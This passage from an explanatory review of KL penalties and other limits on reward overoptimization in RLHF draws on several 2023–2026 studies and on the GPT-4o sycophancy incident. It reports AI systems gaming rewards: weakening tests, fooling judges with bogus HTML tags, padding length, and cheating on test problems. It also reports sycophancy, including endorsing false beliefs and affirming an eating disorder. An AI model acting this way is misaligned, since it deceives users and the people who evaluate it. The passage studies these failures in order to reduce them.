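Cohen and colleagues agree that KL divergence is a better limit than some alternatives, such as total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not where it went. A total variation limit of 10% would let a policy move a tenth of its probability to an output that the reference policy never produces. A KL limit keeps the probability of such an output at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if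 the reference policy imitates the trusted person perfectly.

KL divergence also adds up over separate decisions. If a harmful plan needs ten choices, each of which the reference policy would make 1% of the time regardless of the earlier ones, raising all ten to 90% adds 38 nats. A limit of 10 nats prevents that. But if the reference policy would almost always make the other nine choices after making the first, the total is only 3.8 nats. Refusals work this way, and so did the silent teacher. Whether a KL limit prevents a harmful plan therefore depends largely on how many unlikely choices the plan needs. A dishonest answer usually needs only one, because a model that has claimed success will tend to describe the rest of the work as if it had succeeded.

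Developers can increase the KL divergence needed to reach a bad behavior by choosing a better reference policy. If further training on good examples made the coding assistant weaken tests only once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 100, the divergence needed to reach 90% would roughly double, from 3.8 to 8.0 nats. The bonus that would overcome a penalty with β at 0.1 would rise from 0.68 to 1.14 standard deviations. This would help against small flaws in the reward, but a judge that reads only the test results could easily give a larger bonus. Constraining the situations a policy brings about, instead of its wording, would address the weakened test more directly.

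## Does a KL penalty do more than early stopping, and do other constraints do better?

A KL penalty sometimes does more than early stopping alone, and sometimes less. Gao and colleagues found no difference in gold reward between the two. Newer experiments with a different training algorithm showed a clear benefit from the penalty, while a small controlled experiment showed that it can undo a useful effect of training. Methods that target the reward's errors instead of how far the policy moves from its starting point usually beat a KL penalty, but only by about 2 to 6 percentage points when both runs stop near their best point.

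### A penalty that worked like a stopping rule

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size and varied only the weight of the KL penalty. In this experiment, the penalty acted like early stopping. It made the gold reward level off sooner, but at the same value that an unpenalized run reached when it passed the same KL divergence.

At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones. A penalty discourages changes that add divergence without adding proxy reward, so this fits the exponential solution, which has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. The extra proxy reward did not measurably raise the gold reward, so it was mostly reward error. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other experiments because it only widened the gap between the two rewards.

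It is unclear how far this result generalizes. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which also slows its drift from the initial policy. Even the runs without a KL penalty were therefore constrained, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know why this constraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. They also warn that the result may be sensitive to PPO's settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

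### Experiments where the penalty helps

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions. Their algorithm, Dr.GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They made only one update per batch, so PPO's limit on each update had no effect. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the preference data and also judged the results. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which it preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

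They searched for the best penalty weight at each policy size and stopped every run early. The penalized runs had final win rates 4, 6 and 9 percentage points higher than the unpenalized runs for the smallest, middle and largest policies, respectively. Early stopping alone did not improve the smallest policy. The penalty may have mattered here and not for Gao and colleagues because these runs lacked PPO's limit on policy updates, but the two studies also used different models, data and reward models.

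The effect of a penalty also depended on how exploitable the reward was. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the final answer was checked automatically, which left little to exploit. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 52% accuracy without a penalty and 44% with one. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model graded the answers instead, a policy of the same size fell from 38% to 2% without a penalty and rose to 56% with one. The grading model had the correct answer in its prompt, but the researchers saw policies trained without a penalty fool it with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

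A penalty can also fail where early stopping works. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They tried six penalty weights between 0 and 0.2 and chose 0.01. With that weight, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so at the peak the policy had moved almost 2 nats per token from where it started.

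The win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7% before training to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end. Stopping at the peak would have avoided this 35-point drop, which the KL penalty did not prevent. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold reward also collapsed. Much larger weights kept the policy closer to its starting point but gave up possible gains.

### The penalty keeps the reference policy's habits

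Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. The exponential solution then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, whether the answer is right or exploits a loophole. Suppose also that the reference policy writes the right answer 40% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 6% of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. With β at 0.3, the factor is 28, and the optimal policy writes the right answer 83% of the time and the accepted wrong one 13% of the time. The policy is right far more often, but 13% of accepted answers are still wrong, the same share as before training.

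*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that the researchers could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The model multiplied single digits. On each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, which the researchers had planted in the model's earlier training data.

When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a KL penalty reduced the wrong share of accepted answers from about 13% to 2.5%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where the checker rejects an answer also lowers its probability on the one where the checker accepts it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.3 returned the wrong share to the reference policy's level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

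The opposite happened when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, because nothing lowered that answer's probability. At one of the higher learning rates, unpenalized training raised the wrong share by 60 percentage points, so keeping the reference policy's mix would have been much better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix that training would produce. They have not tested this on a real language model. If it holds there, a developer choosing a penalty needs to know whether the same trick works on many prompts, as well as how large the reward's flaws are.

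### Limiting the situations a policy brings about

A KL penalty on individual decisions can miss their combined effect. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

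Their remedy is to penalize the χ² divergence between how often the trained policy and the reference policy reach each situation and act in a given way there. They can't compute this divergence directly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart and base the penalty on its output. They tried a range of weights for each kind of penalty and report the median of five runs at the best weight.

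The table shows what share of the improvement each penalty achieved in three simulations, where 100% is the improvement from training on the gold reward itself:

| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on choices | 70% | 1% | −3% |
| χ² on choices | 73% | 0% | −8% |
| KL on situations and choices | 76% | 6% | 81% |
| χ² on situations and choices | 84% | 11% | 86% |

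Without any penalty, the policies ended far below the reference policy in all three simulations. For glucose control, switching the penalty from KL to χ² mattered much less than including the situations in it.

For a chatbot that writes a single response, the situation is just the prompt, which the policy can't influence. The two ways of measuring distance are then equivalent, and only the choice between KL and χ² remains. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, the gold score was 16.37 for the reference policy, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the 0.27 spread between KL runs with different random seeds, so it is weak evidence for χ² in chatbots. The researchers expect the situations to matter more for language model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

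The χ² penalty would deter the coding assistant from weakening a test 90% of the time instead of 1%. That change has a χ² divergence of 80. The recommended penalty is σ√(1−r²) times the square root of the divergence, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the gold reward. When r is 0.71, the penalty is 6.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for a KL penalty with β at 0.1. But like the KL penalty, the χ² penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

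*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tightens the inequality from Laidlaw and colleagues by solving for the exact worst case. If g is the proxy gain, in the same units as before, then

$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-g^2}$$

The new bound guarantees a gain for exactly the same policies as the earlier inequality, so it doesn't allow a developer to go any further from the reference policy, but the gain it guarantees for those policies is larger. In the example with independent normal errors, the largest guaranteed gain under KL-regularized training rises from 0.19 to 0.23 standard deviations, and the true gain at that point is 0.44. The paper reports better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in five test environments, and higher and steadier average results across a wide range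 of correlations.

### Avoiding rewards that vanish after a small change

Ackermann and colleagues try to steer training toward policies for which the reward is accurate, even if those policies are far from the reference policy. They argue that exploits often depend on fine details. An answer that fools a judge through odd formatting might lose its high score after a slight change, whereas a good answer would keep its score if reworded slightly. A policy that exploits such a flaw is therefore at a sharp peak of the proxy reward.

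Their method, gradient regularization, favors flatter peaks by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. To estimate the penalty's effect, they compute the gradient, move the parameters a tiny distance along it and compute the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

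The supporting proof assumes that a policy picks points in a continuous space and that the gold reward changes smoothly there. If two nearby responses have very different proxy rewards, at least one of those rewards must then be wrong, and a policy on a flat peak rarely writes such pairs. Text has no natural measure of nearness, so the proof is only a motivation for applying the method to language models. The instruction-following results give it direct support. The table shows win rates for runs that the researchers tuned separately and stopped early:

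| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

On the math problems, gradient regularization also avoided the loss of accuracy caused by the KL penalty. With the automatic check, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 56% accuracy, compared with 52% without any penalty. With the model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 68%, compared with 56% under the KL penalty.

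Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round ran to its optimum, two rounds would be equivalent to one round with half the penalty weight:

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

In practice no fixed weight matched the resets. On Reddit summaries, resets raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy (82.0% against 82.5%). In theory the final policy is the same, so the difference must come from how training gets there. Late in each round, after the proxy reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

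They acknowledge a clear weakness in the method. A reward can be wrong and still flat, and gradient regularization might then favor the error. For example, a judge that overrates confident answers may do so however the policy words them.

### Discounting scores that a small error would reverse

In Dr.GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Ono and colleagues concentrate on errors that get this sign wrong. A reward model typically turns a response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. They calculate how much these weights would have to change before the sign flipped:

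$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Here A_j is the advantage of response j, h_j is its list of features and h̄ is the group's average. A small Δ means that a slightly different reward model would have given the advantage the opposite sign. SignCert-PO moves each advantage toward zero, and sometimes past it, by ε times the distance between h_j and h̄. With ε at 0.1, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 keeps an advantage of 0.3. One with the same advantage and a distance of 10 ends up at −0.5, so training makes it less likely despite its high score. The researchers choose ε so that a fixed share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, changes sign.

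They compared it with a KL penalty alone and with an ensemble, which combines the scores of three reward models. SignCert-PO also kept a KL penalty. The table shows win rates at the end of training:

| Task and policy | Before training | KL penalty alone | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
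| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3 billion | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5 billion | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3 billion | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

In the first row, most of SignCert-PO's advantage comes from not collapsing. At their best points during training, SignCert-PO reached 62.1% and the KL penalty alone 55.8%, so perfect early stopping would have reduced a 39-point gap to 6 points. The remaining gap is evidence that stopping time is not the only difference between the methods. Averaged over the whole run, the reward model correctly ranked 63% of pairs of the policy's own summaries under SignCert-PO and 53% under the KL penalty alone, barely better than guessing.

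Much of the benefit comes from discounting scores close to the group's average. A simpler version that ignored the features and shrank every advantage by the same amount reached 54.3%. SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, since its gold reward also collapsed when the penalty weight was only 0.001.

### Ensembles and quantilizers

An ensemble of reward models lowers the reward for responses on which its members disagree. Ono and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues (2024) showed this reduces reward hacking, but that Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found policies still exploit flaws the members share.

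In the earlier example of judges that overrate long answers, a single judge led to a peak gold reward of 2.0 at 6 nats. Averaging three judges cuts the variance of their independent noise to a third, so the policy uses less KL divergence on noise and reaches its peak at 4.7 nats. The peak reward is still 2.0 because all three judges overrate length equally, and penalizing disagreement wouldn't raise it either.

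Ono and colleagues found that the ensemble did worse than a KL penalty alone on all four summarization tasks and better on both instruction tasks. Using three larger reward models didn't help the smallest policy. The comparison may understate what ensembles can do, because they list the settings they searched for most of the other methods but no search over how heavily to penalize disagreement.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how much more likely any response can become. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from a top share, such as the top 1%. In that case, each response is at most 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, so average harm of any kind can rise at most 100-fold, even if nobody has thought to measure it.

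This quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence could give a 38% probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, but the quantilizer would write it at most 0.01% of the time. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the quantilizer raises their average by 2.67 standard deviations, modestly less than the 3.03 for the best policy with the same KL divergence. But if the reference policy weakens tests 1% of the time and the proxy reward ranks those answers highest, the quantilizer will always weaken the test. Preventing this would require a different reference policy, such as the pessimistic imitator, or a better reward.

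Ono and colleagues tested a related method, BSPO, which confines the policy to responses that the reference policy could plausibly generate. On summaries, it did best for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, at 78.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter one, it reached 63.1%, far below the 89.9% with a KL penalty alone.

### How fair were the comparisons?

Ackermann and colleagues compare the methods most fairly in their instruction-following experiments, because they tuned the strength of every method and stopped every run early. They repeated this three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Gradient regularization clearly beat the other methods when the reward model was weak, but reference resets did slightly better when it was strongest.

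Ono and colleagues also tuned the KL penalty for their smaller policies, but the weights they tried jump from 0.01 to 0.1. A weight in between might have kept the policy nearer its peak. For the larger policies, they used a single weight without tuning it. They also chose every method's settings by its gold reward on the evaluation prompts. No developer could do this, and it probably inflates all the results.

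Both studies trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on the same summarization task and used the same gold reward model. A KL penalty reached 62.2% for Ackermann and colleagues but only 21.0% for Ono and colleagues, or 55.8% at its best point. SignCert-PO reached 60.0%, less than the KL penalty in the Ackermann study. The reward models and training lengths may differ, so this doesn't show that SignCert-PO is worse than a well-tuned penalty. But differences between baselines can be as large as the improvements reported for the new methods. Three researchers, including Johannes Ackermann, worked on both studies, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

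The most useful comparisons for this dispute are those in which both runs stopped near their best point. In these, the KL penalty achieved 72%, 81% and 81% of the win-rate gain from gradient regularization, from the smallest policy to the largest, and 86% of the gain from SignCert-PO. A practitioner can fairly say that a tuned penalty with good stopping gets most of what these methods offer. But both methods in each comparison used the same reward model, so the KL penalty missed 14% to 28% of a gain that was achievable with that reward model.

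A better reward model made a much bigger difference. When Ono and colleagues trained the reward model for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on five times as many comparisons and retuned the penalty, the final win rate on summaries rose from 67% to 95% with a KL penalty alone. The best setting of SignCert-PO added one more point. For the small Pythia policy, however, twenty times the original data made the reward model overfit, and every setting of SignCert-PO then did worse than the KL penalty alone.

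## What do length bias and sycophancy in deployed assistants show?

Training on human preferences tends to make assistants wordier and more inclined to agree with users. In experiments with published settings, KL penalties did not reliably prevent either change. The best-known failure in a product, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, is weaker evidence about KL limits because OpenAI didn't mention using one in its accounts of the update.

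### How a slight preference for length grows

People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, frequently with good reason, since it can contain more information. Real reward models can exaggerate this preference, like the judges in the earlier example that overrated long answers.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a KL penalty weight of 0.04 on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack has upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD has assistant replies that a language model wrote under better and worse instructions. To separate length from other qualities, they compared rewards before and after training among answers of about the same length.

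| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO, penalty weight 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO, penalty weight 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length, at 0.04 | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The reward model trained on WebGPT data amplified a slight preference for longer answers. Labelers chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave nearly equal rewards to both answers in most training pairs. When the models strongly favored one answer, correctly or not, it was usually the longer one.

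Training can make answers much longer with little KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution and training changes only the average length. Making the average answer three standard deviations longer then takes 4.5 nats, however many tokens that adds. With a KL weight of 0.04, the penalty is 0.18, whereas PPO raised the average reward on WebGPT by 0.82, nearly all of it through length. Tripling the weight raises the penalty to 0.54, which is still less than 0.82.

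Tripling the KL penalty prevented most of the growth in length on WebGPT but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. On one of these, Stack, answers were already near the length limit before training. The tripled penalty also reduced quality. Simulated raters preferred the more heavily penalized policy to the standard one 43–45% of the time, compared with 37–42% for the starting model, so it closed less than half of the gap between the starting model and the standard policy. Even larger penalty weights kept training from converging.

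Changing the reward sometimes worked better. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers no longer won more often. The new reward model was less accurate on held-out pairs (62% instead of 70%), but the policy trained on it averaged 148 tokens per answer and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. After another change to the data, the policy wrote answers as long as before and won 58%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. But balancing left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the policy won only 44%.

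One result from Singhal and colleagues supports the view that KL regularization makes an exploitable reward less of a concern. They replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Under the usual KL penalty, the resulting policies beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, about as often as policies trained on the learned rewards. Without the penalty, they won 53%, 58% and 51% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with descriptive text. The raters were language models that may favor length, so these win rates may overstate the quality of the answers.

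Lambert notes that average users also prefer longer, more complete answers, as shown repeatedly by votes on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between two answers. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place there for its Llama 4 Maverick model. An experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji had earned that rank, and the released version later ranked far lower. Meta had tuned the experimental version for the voters, so its long answers were not an accidental result of training.

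Correcting for length doesn't end overoptimization, since the policies of Rafailov and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues also exploited other flaws.

### Preference models that reward agreement

Sycophancy is harder to see than length because an agreeable answer can look like a good one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user mildly suggested a wrong answer.

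The researchers then looked for a cause in the training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected the labelers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

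"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The endorsement usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

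Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n with up to 32 responses, or about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, reduced two of the three kinds measured, including mimicry, in which an assistant repeats a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, both mimicry and the tendency to praise work that the user claims to like increased. The two experiments started from different models, so the optimization method may not be the only reason for the difference.

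A final comparison holds the amount of optimization fixed. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model picked them, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth did. Both selections had a KL divergence of at most 7.3 nats from the prompted model, so the 50-point gap came from the reward.

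### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable responses. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had wanted a more intuitive default personality and had focused too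 much on short-term feedback.

Lambert's explanation is that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to move. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favor answers that share it. This suggests another reason for concern about thumbs ratings, since ChatGPT users give them to replies to their own messages.

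OpenAI's checks before launch mostly came out well:

- Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
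- No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance.

The company launched the model because of positive user signals, and later called this "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) late on Sunday, April 27. It says this quickly mitigated much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

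The A/B tests couldn't correct for the bias in the thumbs ratings because both measured whether users liked the answers. A stopping rule based on such tests wouldn't have stopped the run, just as a second judge with the same bias doesn't catch overlong answers.

### Why a KL limit lets agreement through

Shapira and colleagues work out when a KL-penalized policy becomes more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy endorses it with probability p and corrects it otherwise. If q is the probability after optimization with penalty weight β, then

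$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's endorsements, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Sycophancy rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Under a very strong penalty, this means endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections.

Suppose the reference policy endorses the belief 20% of the time, and the rewards for endorsements and corrections have the same spread, but endorsements score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average. With β at 0.1, the ratio m₁/m₀ is e, and the endorsement rate rises from 20% to 40%. This change takes only 0.11 nats of KL divergence, and a budget of 1 nat would allow a rate of up to 86%. Sycophancy starts to rise as soon as the penalty loosens, so a run that stops at its peak in average quality will include some of the increase.

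To see how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction, Shapira and colleagues instructed models to write 64 endorsements and 64 corrections of the user's error for each of many prompts, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Optimizing harder, by increasing n in best-of-n sampling, made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, where corrections scored higher.

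The same contrast appears in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then pushed back in 11 ways. OLMo-3-7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on checkable answers left the rate about the same.

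Much of the DPO data paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, always marked as preferred, with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen model gave way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the trained model's rate of giving way reached 35%. When they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, it fell to 0.6%. In these conversations, changing the rate from 12% to 35% takes at least 0.18 nats, and changing it from 12% to 0.6% takes at least 0.10, so a KL limit that allowed the drop would also allow much of the rise.

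Hardly any of the training examples involved pushback. Only 4% of the conversations in the full DPO dataset had several turns, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, none of which had a sycophantic reply. Blank and colleagues argue that DPO learns the difference between the two teachers' habits, including habits that no single example displays. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy.

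### Were KL limits in force?

Whether this evidence counts for or against KL limits depends on whether the developers used them. Singhal and colleagues published their penalty weights, so their results show directly that length can grow under a KL penalty. The OLMo runs used DPO, which has a version of the penalty built in. The main text of Sharma and colleagues' paper gives no KL setting for Claude 2.

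OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o mention neither a KL penalty nor a stopping rule. OpenAI may well have used a KL penalty, since it is common practice, but this is a guess. If it did, the penalty failed to prevent a visible change in behavior; otherwise, the incident doesn't test the practitioner's claim.

Some of the bias may also come from the starting model rather than from the reward or the optimization. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from base models to released assistants, and found that two behaviors have different origins.

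- Every base model already leaned toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion pointed the same way in base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.
- Giving up a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" mostly arose in post-training. Three base models did so at most 20% of the time at nearly every level of certainty. Released models did so more than half the time when they had held the answer loosely.

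Even sycophancy can appear before a model is trained on any reward. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. Blank and colleagues, using the official checkpoints, also found a slight decrease during DPO. A tighter KL limit during Tülu's DPO would therefore have preserved more sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, though they argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

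The starting model can't account for all of the length bias and sycophancy. Answers on WebGPT more than doubled in length during PPO, and OLMo abandoned correct answers more than twice as often after DPO as before it. OpenAI considered the version of GPT-4o it restored more balanced than the one it withdrew, although the company hasn't explained how the two were related in training.

Alternatively, users may have gotten what they wanted. If the gold reward is a user's immediate approval, the GPT-4o update may not have been overoptimized, because the A/B tests suggested that approval had risen. The problem would then be a mismatch between immediate approval and OpenAI's longer-term aims, which neither a KL limit nor early stopping is designed to fix. OpenAI did aim for a friendlier personality, but its published guidelines for model behavior explicitly discourage sycophancy. Research offers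 little help in determining what users want. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies of sycophancy don't evaluate how people perceive it.

### Are such faults mild and correctable?

A practitioner can reply that nobody should expect a training recipe to be perfect, that longer answers and excess politeness are mild faults, and that such faults can be corrected. The evidence supports the last point. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and the balanced Stack data and the swapped labels each removed a bias by changing the training signal.

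Some of ChatGPT's responses after the GPT-4o update were dangerous, and it had 500 million weekly users at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relates a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the update as endorsing harmful content. *Rolling Stone* reported on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. According to the commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, this was already happening before the update, which made it much worse. These anecdotes don't establish how often such harm occurred, but they show that a fault can be mild for the average user and serious for a few.

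Shapira and colleagues found that most rewards they measured favored correcting the user, and that optimizing for those rewards reduced sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can correct sycophancy, because comparisons between two responses lose the difference between a better answer and a more agreeable one. Shapira's results suggest that this claim is too strong for every reward. But collecting more of the same data may still be a poor remedy, since Sharma and colleagues found that people chose truthful responses less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

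Removing bad examples also works poorly when no example is visibly bad. Blank and colleagues filtered up to 60,000 examples out of the OLMo data with a method that had removed other unwanted behaviors, but this had only weak effects on sycophancy. Sycophancy increased less when a variety of models wrote the preferred and rejected answers than when one strong model was paired with one weak one, so a developer can reduce the problem by changing which models write the answers.

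Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, β ln(m₁/m₀), from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In their worked example, this is 0.1 standard deviations. Of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. They haven't tested the penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The penalty needs a detector that recognizes endorsement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

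A developer also has to verify that a correction worked, and the obvious test can mislead. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the log-probability gap between a model's answer and the next option two to twenty times as large. A suggestion placed before the question therefore changed fewer answers, even when it shifted the model's probabilities as much as before. Post-trained models followed such suggestions on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, but on 61–100% when the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered. A developer who tested only suggestions placed before the question could conclude that training had made the assistant less sycophantic, and release one that usually gives in when a user disagrees.

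## What happens when reinforcement learning gets more compute and the KL term is dropped?

Many developers who train reasoning models and coding agents with a lot of compute have dropped the KL penalty, and benchmark scores have kept rising. Developers then have to prevent cheating with a reward that is hard to game and limits on what the model can access while it works, and they have had to keep fixing both. In one comparison, the same training recipe produced a model that cheated on 0.5% of test problems when the training tasks had no deliberate loopholes and on 52% when they did.

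### Why long outputs strain a KL budget

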